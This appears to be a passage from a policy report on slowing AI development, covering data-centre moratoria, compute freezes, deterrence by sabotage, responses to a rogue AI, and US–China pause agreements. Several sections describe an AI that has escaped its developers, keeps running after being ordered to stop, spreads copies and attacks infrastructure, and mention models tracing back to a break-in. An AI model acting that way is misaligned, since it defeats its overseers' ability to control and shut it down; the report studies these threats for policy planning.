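Long and Webb (2026) wrote in *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* that AI advocates feared other Democrats would copy Hochul. The governors-elect of Texas, Georgia and Maine have called for pauses (Ruddock 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). Some governors prefer milder measures. Washington's governor, Bob Ferguson, backed tighter rules in December, while environmental justice groups asked for a moratorium (Sundberg 2026, *Ferguson Backs Data Center Regulations, Advocates Push Moratorium*).

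New York acted within six weeks of its legislature's vote, which is very fast compared with the ozone treaty or the AI Act. But a single state's pause hardly slows AI. None of the five largest planned sites on Epoch AI's list is in New York, and developers can build in Ohio or abroad instead. A pause in Texas would matter more, since OpenAI's Abilene site is there, but even that would leave finished data centres running. Construction has already begun on the five largest planned sites, and Epoch AI expects it to finish in 2027 or 2028, so a ban on new projects alone would do little for the first year or two.

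A federal moratorium would prevent developers from avoiding one state's limits by building in another. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced one in March 2026, and unlike most local measures it is explicitly about AI. Sanders's office presents it as a way to slow AI development and "give democracy a chance to catch up" (*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June. According to her office, it would stop new construction and the expansion of existing sites until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation (*Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

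A moratorium in one country could move construction overseas. The Senate bill's ban on exporting AI chips to countries without similar protections is meant to prevent this (*Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*). Together, the moratorium and the export ban would nearly freeze new hardware, at least for chips made by American companies.

WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to advance in either chamber when its sponsors announced it. Its prospects have improved somewhat. In June, Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called for a freeze on construction, and his party takes over the House in January. But in *AI’s Economic Reckoning*, Guggenheim (2026) describes Democrats as divided. Josh Gottheimer, who co-chairs their AI commission,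 wants to keep building to stay ahead of China.

### Would the same voters limit AI itself?

In the Economist/YouGov poll of late May and early June, 60 percent of Americans opposed building data centres in their own communities and 24 percent supported it. Majorities of Democrats (64 percent), independents (63 percent) and Republicans (52 percent) were opposed. Overall, 48 percent thought new data centres were bad for the country and 22 percent thought they were good for it.

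Most of the complaints concern the buildings. Trapnell lists their use of water, electricity and land, the noise of cooling systems and generators, and pressure on local grids. Ruddock adds tax breaks. In Texas, the sales tax exemption for data centres is projected to cost $3.3 billion, and an organiser there told Ruddock that rural voters compared this with the lack of money for their schools.

A developer could resolve nearly all of these complaints and still build a data centre with just as much compute. It could generate its own electricity, recycle its cooling water, pay local taxes and choose a remote site.

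Congress has so far responded mainly to the complaints about cost. On 30 September, a Senate bill on data centres' energy costs won 57 votes, three fewer than it needed, according to Associated Press' *Data Center Bill Falls Short in Senate as Lawmakers Take Final Votes* (2026). On 9 November, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to take up a broader bill that would make AI companies pay for the power and grid upgrades their sites require. It would also speed up federal approval of large energy and infrastructure projects, according to Greenwood's *Senators who voted against data centers paying own energy bills* (2026). The bill could protect households from higher bills and help developers build faster.

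The YouGov poll also found that 65 percent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly. Added to the 60 percent who opposed a local data centre, that makes 125 percent, so at least a quarter must hold both views. The true share is probably higher, but the published figures do not give it. Only 22 percent agreed that if anybody builds superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die, and 50 percent disagreed. This suggests that few opponents of data centres are thinking about extinction, although someone can reject a claim that stark and still want limits on AI.

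Campaigners for restraint should expect help with moratoria but much less with caps on research compute, which would not lower anyone's electricity bill. The alliance could last as long as data centres cause trouble for their neighbours, but it would weaken if Congress made the companies pay. A moratorium slows the growth of computing whatever its supporters' reasons, and it could give Congress time to debate AI itself.

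### What a one-year freeze would do

If every country stopped installing AI chips for the whole of 2027, the halt would begin with a world stock of about 38 million "H100 equivalents", on the estimate below. Researchers use this unit for the computing done by one H100, a chip that Nvidia began selling in 2022. The world had more than 15 million H100 equivalents at the start of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The estimate of 38 million assumes that the stock grows 2.5-fold during 2026, the same yearly rate as the quarterly additions.

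What happens next depends on the factories:

| H100 equivalents in use | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No freeze | 38 million | 94 million | 234 million |
| Freeze in 2027, factories keep producing | 38 million | 38 million | 234 million |
| Freeze in 2027, factories stop too | 38 million | 38 million | 94 million |

These figures assume that nobody retires old chips, that owners install any stockpile during 2028, and that idle factories resume production at the rate they had reached when they stopped. At the end of the freeze, developers would have 40 percent of the compute they would have had without it.

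That would still be a lot of hardware. The largest site in the world, New Carlisle, has roughly 700,000 H100 equivalents, according to Epoch AI, which would be less than 2 percent of the frozen stock. A developer that wanted a bigger training run could connect several sites or take chips away from its customers. A company that used half its compute for customers could double its research compute by cutting them off, which would make up for about nine months of lost growth. It might be able to keep those customers by serving them with fewer chips, because Epoch estimates that the cost of running a model at a given level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level.

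Better algorithms would add to this. Carlsmith's starting estimate is that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, which implies a 2.8-fold gain over a year. By the end of 2027, the 38 million frozen H100 equivalents could do what about 106 million could have done with the methods of a year earlier. Without a freeze, the combined gain from chips and methods would be about sevenfold. If AI progress follows this combined gain, the year of the freeze would bring a little over six months of ordinary progress, a delay of five or six months.

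The delay would be longer if researchers ran short of chips for experiments, and shorter if AI sped up the search for better methods. A freeze would have to last several years, or come with caps on research compute, to cause a much longer delay.

### Would progress jump when the limit ends?

While a law forbids large training runs, factories keep making chips and researchers keep finding better methods. Developers can use all of these when the law expires. At the rates above, after a one-year ban on large runs they would have 2.5 times as many chips, and their methods would be 2.8 times as efficient, so their first new run could use about seven times as much effective compute as the last one before the ban. This is called the overhang objection, and it is a good argument against the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 open letter.

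Calero thinks a short pause can be worse than none. Time is most valuable in what he calls a "critical window", when AI is capable enough for researchers to study the real dangers but not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. A pause that ends before the window delays its start, but progress then rebounds and AI passes through the window faster than if nobody had paused. He would start slowing AI development before the window and continue throughout it, with limits that rise gradually. A growing overhang also makes a limit harder to enforce, because more developers can afford to break it and each has more to gain.

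A limit on hardware leaves less pent-up progress to be released when the limit ends. Developers can keep training on the chips they have, so each improvement in methods soon goes into a new model and people see the results as they come. If factories stop making AI chips, no stockpile builds up either. The last row of the table stays a full year behind the path without a freeze, while in the row above it the delay disappears once owners have installed their stockpiled chips.

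In Gan's model, a one-year freeze that begins on the first day of the 18-month takeoff adds a little under two months if chips pile up in warehouses and developers install them all when the freeze ends. If the chip factories stop as well, the freeze adds about seven months.

Some overhang would remain even then, because engineers could design better chips during the freeze and manufacturers could prepare new production lines for when it ended. But Calero points out that long limits also shrink the overhang. Chips get cheaper and better partly because manufacturers make so many of them, so years of weak demand would slow hardware progress. The effect would be small in a six-month pause but could be large over five years.

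### Control of compute as a political weapon

A government that decides who may use advanced chips would have power over research, business, the army and much of the media. A leader could use the danger of AI to justify taking that power and then refuse to give it up. Critics of strict controls think this risk is bigger than the one the controls are meant to reduce, especially while democratic institutions are weakening in several countries. The worst case would be a permanent dictatorship, which some of them think could be worse than human extinction.

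Regulating AI chips may require more surveillance than regulating uranium, which supporters of controls often say governments already do without becoming tyrannies. Uranium in large quantities has two main uses, bombs and electricity, and inspectors can watch the enrichment plants without knowing what people do with the electricity. AI chips, like other computer chips, have many legitimate uses. A regulator who wants to allow those and forbid dangerous research may have to look at what each customer is doing. Critics doubt that anyone can build a system that identifies only the dangerous work and keeps everything else private.

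Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a ban need not affect ordinary people, who do not own dozens of top AI chips. Existing chatbots could stay, as could medical AI under supervision. This is persuasive as long as dangerous AI needs a large data centre, because inspectors would deal with a few dozen companies rather than the public. It becomes less persuasive as compute needs fall, because inspections that began at gigawatt sites might eventually extend to office servers.

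Krueger uses the objection as a reason to remove the hardware early, since chips that do not exist need no monitoring. If governments leave the chips in circulation and dangerous AI becomes cheap, he expects them to gradually adopt mass surveillance as the only way left to control it. His plan would need some surveillance of chip specialists, but they are a small group. It would also need an international authority strong enough to stop any country from rebuilding its factories, and that authority would be very hard to hold to account.

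Doing nothing could also concentrate power. If a company or government were the first to build a superintelligence and could control it, that company or government could dominate everyone else even without a licensing system. A limit that also applied to the government's own projects would prevent this, but exempting them could make it more likely.

The risk of abuse differs greatly among these measures. A moratorium on new data centres gives officials little new power over anyone, because it applies to every builder and a court can read the rule. Caps on research compute are riskier because they require inspectors to see companies' internal records, which could be misused. Remote shutdown is the most dangerous, since an official who can switch off a rogue training run in minutes could switch off a newspaper's servers just as quickly if they used the same chips. A legislature could require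 several independent officials to approve a shutdown and a judge to review it within days. Those safeguards would slightly delay an emergency shutdown, and a government that already controlled its courts could ignore them.

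## Disabling AI infrastructure by force

Laws and voluntary pledges can fail. A rival state can ignore another country's cap on computing power, and an AI system that has escaped its developers may keep running after they order it to stop. A government could then use force, from cyberattacks to air strikes, to keep a rival state from finishing an AI project that people still control or to stop an AI that nobody controls any more. Deterring a rival works best if nobody has to carry out the threat, but an emergency response to a runaway AI has to actually stop it.

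### Threatening a rival's project

The best-known plan for deterrence is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate the world through AI can expect its rivals to wreck its AI project. The name imitates mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks first because the other could still retaliate. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

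AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* explains the reasoning. A state that builds a superintelligence will either keep control of it or lose control. If it keeps control, it can threaten its rivals' security, and if it loses control, every state is in danger. The rivals are worse off either way, so they have reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds. Deterrence would then take four steps:

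1. Each side's intelligence services watch the other side's leading AI projects.
2. Each government makes clear which developments it will not tolerate. One such red line might be letting AI systems take over the research that produces better AI.
3. When a project nears the red line, the rival threatens to disable it. Longterm Wiki's *MAIM (Mutually Assured AI Malfunction)* describes an escalation ladder that runs from espionage to strikes on data centres.
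4. The government behind the project holds back, because it expects to lose the project anyway.

The last step depends on the odds. Let V be what a state gains by winning the race, C what it loses if rivals wreck its project, and q the chance that they notice the project and disable it in time. Racing does not pay if

q > V / (V + C)

If V is twice as large as C, q has to be above two thirds. Rivals who detected 90 percent of projects and disabled 80 percent of those would narrowly achieve this, with a q of 72 percent. But if V is 20 times as large as C, q has to be above 95 percent. Deterrence is therefore least reliable against governments that expect superintelligence to settle the balance of power for good, because they will put V very high.

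The threat also has to be believable. A government will carry it out only if it fears the rival's superintelligence more than the rival's retaliation.

MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that MAIM requires AI projects to be secure enough to keep terrorists from stealing the models, yet insecure enough for rival states to see their progress and sabotage them. The protections Anthropic is adding against theft would make MAIM less stable if they worked against foreign intelligence services.

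### Would the threat work?

According to Longterm Wiki, critics at MIRI, RAND and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy doubt that states could observe each other well enough or agree on clear red lines. METR's study of Anthropic supports them, because estimates of the company's speed-up still varied widely even with access to internal data. A foreign spy agency would usually know less. If progress comes in small steps, each step may also look too minor to justify an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to spell out their escalation ladders in advance, which would help prevent misunderstandings about the response but wouldn't help states measure how far a project has got.

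A state that fears sabotage can also spread its chips over many sites or put them underground. In Gan's model, the speed of progress is proportional to the square root of research compute, so destroying half of a developer's compute would slow its progress by only 29 percent, and halving its pace would require destroying three quarters. MIRI's team thinks sabotage is probably feasible for now, because frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but warns that this could change.

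The most serious criticism is that sabotage could start a war between nuclear powers. An air strike on a data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia would be an attack on a nuclear-armed country. Hendrycks and colleagues propose building large data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and attackers could begin with covert cyberattacks. Covert sabotage is less likely to provoke a war, but it is a weaker deterrent, since the victim may blame the failure on a software bug and try again.

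*The Jackpot Jinx or why Superintelligence Strategy is wrong* argues that MAIM does not settle into a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own choice, and that the uncertainty encourages miscalculation. The first claim is too strong as a general claim, because in the inequality above, restraint is an equilibrium if q is high enough and the rivals really would attack. But no government knows q, and two governments that estimate it differently could easily blunder into a conflict.

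*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies to critics that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. On this view, threats of sabotage will arise whether or not anyone recommends them, and governments can only choose whether to make them more stable. According to Longterm Wiki, supporters also see MAIM as a basis for later cooperation and verification.

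History gives some reason to doubt that superpowers always use force to stop a rival's dangerous project. The United States did not attack the Soviet nuclear programme before the first Soviet test in 1949, and in 1963 and 1964 it considered attacking China's but decided against it. Superintelligence might be a bigger threat than a rival's first bomb, which would make an attack more likely. Still, a government can want to stop a project and conclude that it can't do so without unacceptable losses or risks.

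Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also at RAND, argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States should become more resilient and better able to counter AI-enabled military threats, instead of trying to win the AI race or restrict its pace. This strategy avoids the risks of a preventive attack, but it would help little against a superintelligence that nobody could survive.

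### Air strikes to enforce a treaty

Unlike MAIM, Yudkowsky's proposal calls for a treaty. In Time magazine in March 2023, he argued for a worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of AI chips, he wrote, other countries must be willing to bomb the cluster. He thought they should fear a shooting war less than a violation of the ban, and he was willing to accept some risk of nuclear war.

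In his view, a superintelligence built anywhere would kill everyone, so a ban that binds only its signatories would protect nobody, and destroying a data centre would be self-defence even against a country that never signed. A believable threat might also make bombing unnecessary. Compared with MAIM, a treaty would set one red line for everybody, including the countries that enforce it, and draft treaties provide for peaceful steps before any attack.

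But a government that thinks the danger is imaginary would see such a strike as unprovoked aggression. The United Nations Charter allows force only in self-defence or with the approval of the Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France each have a veto. Strikes are therefore a much more plausible way to enforce a treaty against weaker countries than against the United States or China, where most of the leading AI companies are based.

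A successful strike can also drive a project into hiding. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded by greatly expanding a secret nuclear weapons programme. A government whose AI sites were bombed would keep its knowledge of algorithms and could use it to try again at smaller, better hidden sites.

### The attacks on data centres in the Gulf

In 2026 Iran attacked commercial data centres, though not to slow down AI. The United States and Israel began their war on Iran on 28 February. Before dawn the next day, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. Kahn (2026) reports in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that experts believe these were the first deliberate air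 strikes on data centres in any war.

Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military. RUSI, a British defence think tank, suggests three motives, which may have overlapped. Iran could have wanted to harm the Gulf states and American companies, to disrupt or learn about military computing, and to make ordinary people feel the war by interrupting banking and payments. RUSI thinks Iran very probably did not know whether the American or Israeli military used these particular sites. The US military does use AWS for some of its work, including running Claude, but nobody outside the military knows whether the attacks affected this work.

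AWS reported structural damage, power failures and water damage from firefighting. On 15 September, six and a half months after the strikes, it said it could not restore data held only in its Bahrain region or in one of its three zones in the Emirates, which are groups of data centres kept separate so that they do not all fail together. It was still working on the other two zones, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). AWS designs its services to survive the loss of one zone, but the damage in Bahrain spread across several zones, more than its backup arrangements could handle, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026).

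Most customers nevertheless got their systems running again by moving to other regions. AWS said it was replacing the damaged infrastructure, as Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. Amazon had committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026, mostly for new infrastructure.

The strikes may have harmed future construction more than existing computing. MSN's *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026) describes plans for a 5-gigawatt complex in Abu Dhabi, with almost five times the power of the largest AI site now operating. OpenAI was to be the first tenant, but by mid-September it had not signed a lease. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the Emirates were also considering underground data centres, the kind of hardening that MAIM's critics expect.

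Iran also widened its threats after the strikes, when an Iranian news agency published a list of "legitimate targets" that included the offices and infrastructure of Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia. RUSI notes that American and Israeli attacks hit Iran's digital infrastructure as well. Because the war had already begun, it is impossible to tell how much the attacks on data centres escalated it. They are also weak evidence of how China or the United States would respond to a strike on its own soil in peacetime.

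For AI, the clearest evidence is about how long recovery takes. A few drones disabled large data centres for more than half a year, which is over a third of Gan's 18-month takeoff. A similar attack could greatly delay a government whose only frontier project was at one site. A company with spare chips elsewhere could continue from a copy, as Amazon's customers did.

### Stopping an AI that nobody controls

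Copies are an even bigger problem if the target is an AI trying to survive. Vermeer (2025) considers this case in the RAND publication *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. He assumes the AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and imminently threatens human well-being and the survival of the US government. He looks for responses with global reach that the United States could carry out alone and at short notice.

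| Option | Intended effect | Main reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space | Electromagnetic pulses damage electronics and power supplies over wide areas | Unpredictable damage, enormous harm to people, risk of nuclear retaliation |
| Global internet shutdown | The AI cannot spread or coordinate its copies | Too many routes and owners, and people need the internet too |
| Specialised AI tools | Programs delete the rogue AI or use up the computing power it needs | Nobody has shown that they would work, and they might escape control themselves |

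A high-altitude nuclear explosion produces a pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. Nobody can tell how well it would work against data centres without trying it, because buildings weaken the pulse and modern electronics have some protection. Strong pulses also cover a fairly small area, and Vermeer estimates that reaching a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. These explosions would look to other nuclear powers like the start of a nuclear war. They would also wreck the power grids and communications that people would need to fight whatever remained of the AI, so an attack makes sense only if it hurts the AI more than it hurts humanity.

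An internet shutdown would do less physical damage, but the internet has no central switch. Many of the companies that carry its traffic are outside the United States, and data can usually take another route. The easiest method would be to disable the directory that translates website names into numerical addresses, which people rely on but an AI could bypass by using the addresses directly. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to organise its removal without the internet.

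Vermeer considers specialised AI tools highly speculative, but more likely to work than the other two options. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. A "hunter-killer" AI would track the rogue down and delete it. The hunter could run on whole data centres while the rogue relied on stolen computing power, but it might need nearly as much independence as its target to win. People would then have to trust the hunter to stay under control, so this response, unlike bombs or a cut cable, depends partly on the alignment research whose failure it is supposed to make up for.

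Vermeer concludes that existing tools probably would not work, that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that preventing one matters most. Force might still work against some runaway AIs. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, which he thinks would be better if the AI were in places people could identify.

### A simulated emergency

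Before using any of these measures, a government would have to know what was attacking it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise that tested this. RAND ran the same scenario four times, beginning in spring 2025, with different groups of 11 to 14 people. Each group played the senior members of the US National Security Council for two hours and advised the president on a crisis. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts.

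In the first half, the players learn that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and power and water systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread worldwide and are taking over factories.

The players' advice depended almost entirely on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to prepare for a Chinese move against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted an international coalition that included China. An attack by a rogue AI would require rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. The players could hardly mobilise against China while working closely with it, so a wrong guess in the first week could rule out the response they needed.

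The game supplied the answer after a week. In July 2026, OpenAI took nine days after the break-in at Hugging Face to trace the attack to its own models, even though it had its own agents' records to search. MAIM could make such mistakes more likely, because governments that expected sabotage from each other would readily suspect each other whenever a data centre failed, even if an AI or an ordinary fault had caused the failure.

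Some responses made sense whoever was to blame, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. But the players did not know which systems to unplug first, or whether the government could shut down the dangerous ones without shutting down everything. They wanted experts who could quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI, communications that the AI could not have compromised, backups for essential services and a private channel to China. Many thought that an AI as widespread as the one in the second half might be nearly impossible to stop.

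A two-hour game cannot predict how a real crisis would go, and RAND wrote the scenario to be difficult. The game is better evidence about preparation, because participants with government experience kept asking for plans and tools that did not exist.

### Force gets harder as AI spreads

The best time to use force against an AI project is while it relies on a few sites and little else depends on it. In a gradual takeoff, that is also when the evidence of danger is weakest. By the time a government decides to act after an incident, the same capabilities may exist in many more places. Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) notes that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres.

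The share of the world's AI chips that an attacker would have to destroy could rise quickly. If algorithms improve at the rate Carlsmith uses as a starting assumption, the compute needed for a given level of performance falls to an eighth in two years. If the world's stock of AI chips keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it becomes about six times as large over the same period. A world with enough chips for one project at a given level would then have enough for 50 two years later, and an attacker would have to destroy 98 percent of the chips to leave enough for only one.

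As dependence on AI grows, an attack on data centres also becomes harder to justify under the laws of war. RUSI explains that armies may attack a site with both civilian and military uses only if it meets certain legal criteria and the expected military benefit outweighs the harm to civilians. Attackers usually can't see which customers are using a commercial data centre at a given moment, and those customers' work can move elsewhere before the attack.

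A slow takeoff gives governments more time to prepare off switches and emergency procedures. They could also use the time to require companies to keep frontier training at a few dedicated sites, separate from the systems that run hospitals and payments. Those sites would be much easier to switch off in an emergency without harming the public, but also easier for a rival to attack.

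## Whether the United States and China could agree to slow down

A government risks a war if it attacks a rival's data centres, and risks losing its lead if it slows down alone. A slowdown that both the United States and China accepted would avoid both problems, and most frontier AI development happens in those two countries. Researchers have drafted such agreements in some detail, but the two governments have so far agreed only to warn each other about AI incidents and to keep talking.

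### Two draft agreements

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains MIRI's draft treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition and form its first governing council, which could later admit other powerful states. MIRI's team expects nearly every other country to join, either in return for security and access to computing or under the threat of sanctions. The team wants worldwide coverage because it thinks a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months if the United States paused alone, and somebody else might catch up in a couple of years if both countries paused.

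The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Smaller runs would need neither. The ban's threshold is low, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, but people could still use existing models. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. At half their peak speed, 16 H100s would take about two weeks to reach the lower threshold and four years to reach the upper one.

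Better methods would weaken a cap on compute, so the draft also bans research that advances toward superintelligence or could defeat the monitoring. Governments would check compliance partly through interviews and whistleblowers. The research ban is probably the hardest part to define, because the same experiment can make a model more capable or help researchers understand it.

The agreement would be phased in, building on present arrangements. Governments have to find existing chips and track new ones before they can monitor them, which determines part of the order. Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips. Later, tamper-resistant monitoring built into the chips could reduce the number of inspections and allow the chips to be used for more purposes.

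Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty would mean giving up America's lead, losing some benefits of AI and risking leaks of secrets, and that the political will for it does not exist.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development without stopping it permanently. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American government makes only good decisions, while other governments behave as the group thinks they really would. Without the agreement, the scenario has superintelligence arriving in 2030.

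| Date in the scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The two countries make a deal, declare their compute and halt large-scale AI research for about six months |
| Early 2030s | Companies train new models in jointly monitored data centres, under a capability ceiling that both countries raise together |
| 2035 | Both countries pause at the level of top human experts |
| 2035–2040 | AI systems at that level work on alignment in heavily guarded data centres |
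| 2040 | Development restarts and leads to superintelligence |

*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a scenario in which, even with a slowdown, the economy roughly doubles every year and only 8 percent of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, wants the final stretch of AI development to take perhaps a decade instead of a single year, Axios' *First look* (2026) reports.

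MIRI's plan would ban dangerous research, whereas Plan A would make frontier companies publish their algorithms, but not their trained models, so that everyone could see what the others were doing. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that somebody might then publish a method efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. The commenter wanted to restrict the spread of research and have each country place officials in the other's laboratories. Another commenter replied that both governments would then have the efficient method and could each run it in secret.

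Plan A also has an unusual penalty for ending the deal. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* explains that China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy its own chips before the other could seize them.

China might accept a slowdown because it is losing the race and an enforced tie would improve its position. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* adds that China has its own reasons to fear losing control of AI. The United States would give up more, and Plan A predicts strong opposition from the leading AI companies.

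In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that the plan mistakes a shared interest for a bargain that each side has reason to keep. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan explains how to make computing visible but has no procedure for making decisions. The plan would need one if, for example, Washington wanted to raise the capability ceiling and Beijing did not.

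Plan A is not very confident either. According to Friedman, its authors individually give it a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening, and they estimate a 48 percent chance that such a deal would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk is the same every year, it is about 6 percent a year, and the deal has slightly less than an even chance of lasting from 2029 to 2040. A thirty-year halt, which MIRI might need, would have about a 14 percent chance of lasting.

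Plan A favors continuing to develop AI during the deal mainly because of these odds. It accepts that a full halt would be better if the agreement were stable and more capable AI would not help much with safety. MIRI's team thinks more capable systems would themselves be too dangerous to build, even if the deal were likely to fail.

### What happens to a country that slows down alone

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* adds a rival to the takeoff model from earlier in the report. The follower starts six months behind the leader and makes progress in two ways. Its own research adds capability at a speed a, and each month it also closes a share δ of the remaining gap by learning from the leader. If the leader stops when the gap is G₀, the follower catches up in

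T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG₀/a)

This formula treats a as constant, although the full model lets the follower's research accelerate. The follower learns quickly from the leader when the gap is large, and more slowly as it closes. In the full model, this learning supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. Gan derives that figure from the AI Futures Project's judgement that the follower would need 12 months to erase a six-month lead.

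The leading country can therefore slow down for longer than its lead suggests without being overtaken. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. According to Rodriguez and Cox, he argues that slowing American progress would slow China too, because Chinese developers rely so much on American advances.

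The design of the American rules would matter, however. Gan compares several policies, assuming that the follower races at full speed. The first column of results assumes that whichever country finishes the takeoff first ends the danger from both. The second assumes that the other country continues until it finishes too.

| Leader's policy | Chance of catastrophe if the first to finish ends the danger | Chance if both countries finish |
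|---|---|---|
| Race at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Slow down enough to keep monthly risk below a ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Use only older models for research | 87% | 97% |
| Spend 25% of compute on safety, taken from customers | 57% | 99% |
| Spend 5% on capability research and 25% on safety throughout | 41% | 86% |
| Pause for 12 months and do safety research | 29% | 94% |

The risk ceiling and the delay in using new models make the leader's own AI safer. But they slow the leader mainly near the end of the takeoff, when models are most dangerous, which gives the follower time to build equally dangerous ones. Fixed shares of compute spread the delay over the whole takeoff, and a pause at the start delays the leader while capabilities are still relatively low.

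This is a problem for Amodei's November proposals, which include a delay before companies may use new models for research and a rule that capabilities must wait for safety. In Gan's versions, the leader is at some point only 3.9 months from being caught under the first rule and 1.5 months under the second. A delay of 60 to 90 days might do much less harm, but also less good. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that whoever wins the race ends the danger for everyone. Without that assumption, neither rule is worse than racing, but none of the leader's policies makes the world even moderately safe.

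### How both countries could gain from a pause

If both countries stop improving their models but continue safety research, neither falls behind. A 12-month joint pause is only slightly safer than a 12-month pause by the leader alone, with a 27 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 29 percent. A joint pause helps mainly because it can last longer. The chance of catastrophe falls to 7 percent after 24 months and 2.3 percent after 36, again assuming that the first country to finish ends the danger. If the other country also finishes, the chance after a 24-month pause is 79 percent.

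Each government could still hope to do better by cheating. In Gan's example, its result is:

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| You pause | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| You advance | 3.2 | 1.0 |

In the model, survival is worth 1 to each country and strategic control is worth another 4. The countries share control equally if both pause or both race to develop AI, but if only one pauses, the other takes all of it. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one develops AI and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A joint pause gives each country 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, and a race gives each 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0. Without monitoring, both race, as the companies did in their prisoner's dilemma.

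Monitoring makes cheating risky. If inspectors catch a secret advance in time, the other country restarts its own programme and the cheating country's payoff is only 1.0, the same as in a race. Otherwise its payoff is 3.2. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches 32 percent.

"In time" means before the cheat has caught up, and this period is the response window. If the window lasts w months and inspectors make discoveries at a rate of m per month, the chance of catching a cheat is 1 − e^(−mw). Deterrence therefore requires

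m ≥ 0.383 / w

Monitoring at rate m reduces each country's payoff by 27 × m, while cooperation is worth only 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept a rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.056 discoveries a month. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 6.89 months, a threshold Gan calls the critical window.

### Why time runs out during the pause

The pause freezes AI models, but both countries keep adding chips. In Gan's model, compute doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts later has more compute and closes the same gap faster. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 after one year and 5.74 after two. After 18.9 months it drops below 6.89 months, and from then on, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than cooperation is worth.

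Inspectors would have less time to catch a violation as the pause went on, but comparing American and Chinese models would not reveal this because the gap between them would not have changed. Inspectors who needed ten months to find a violation would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

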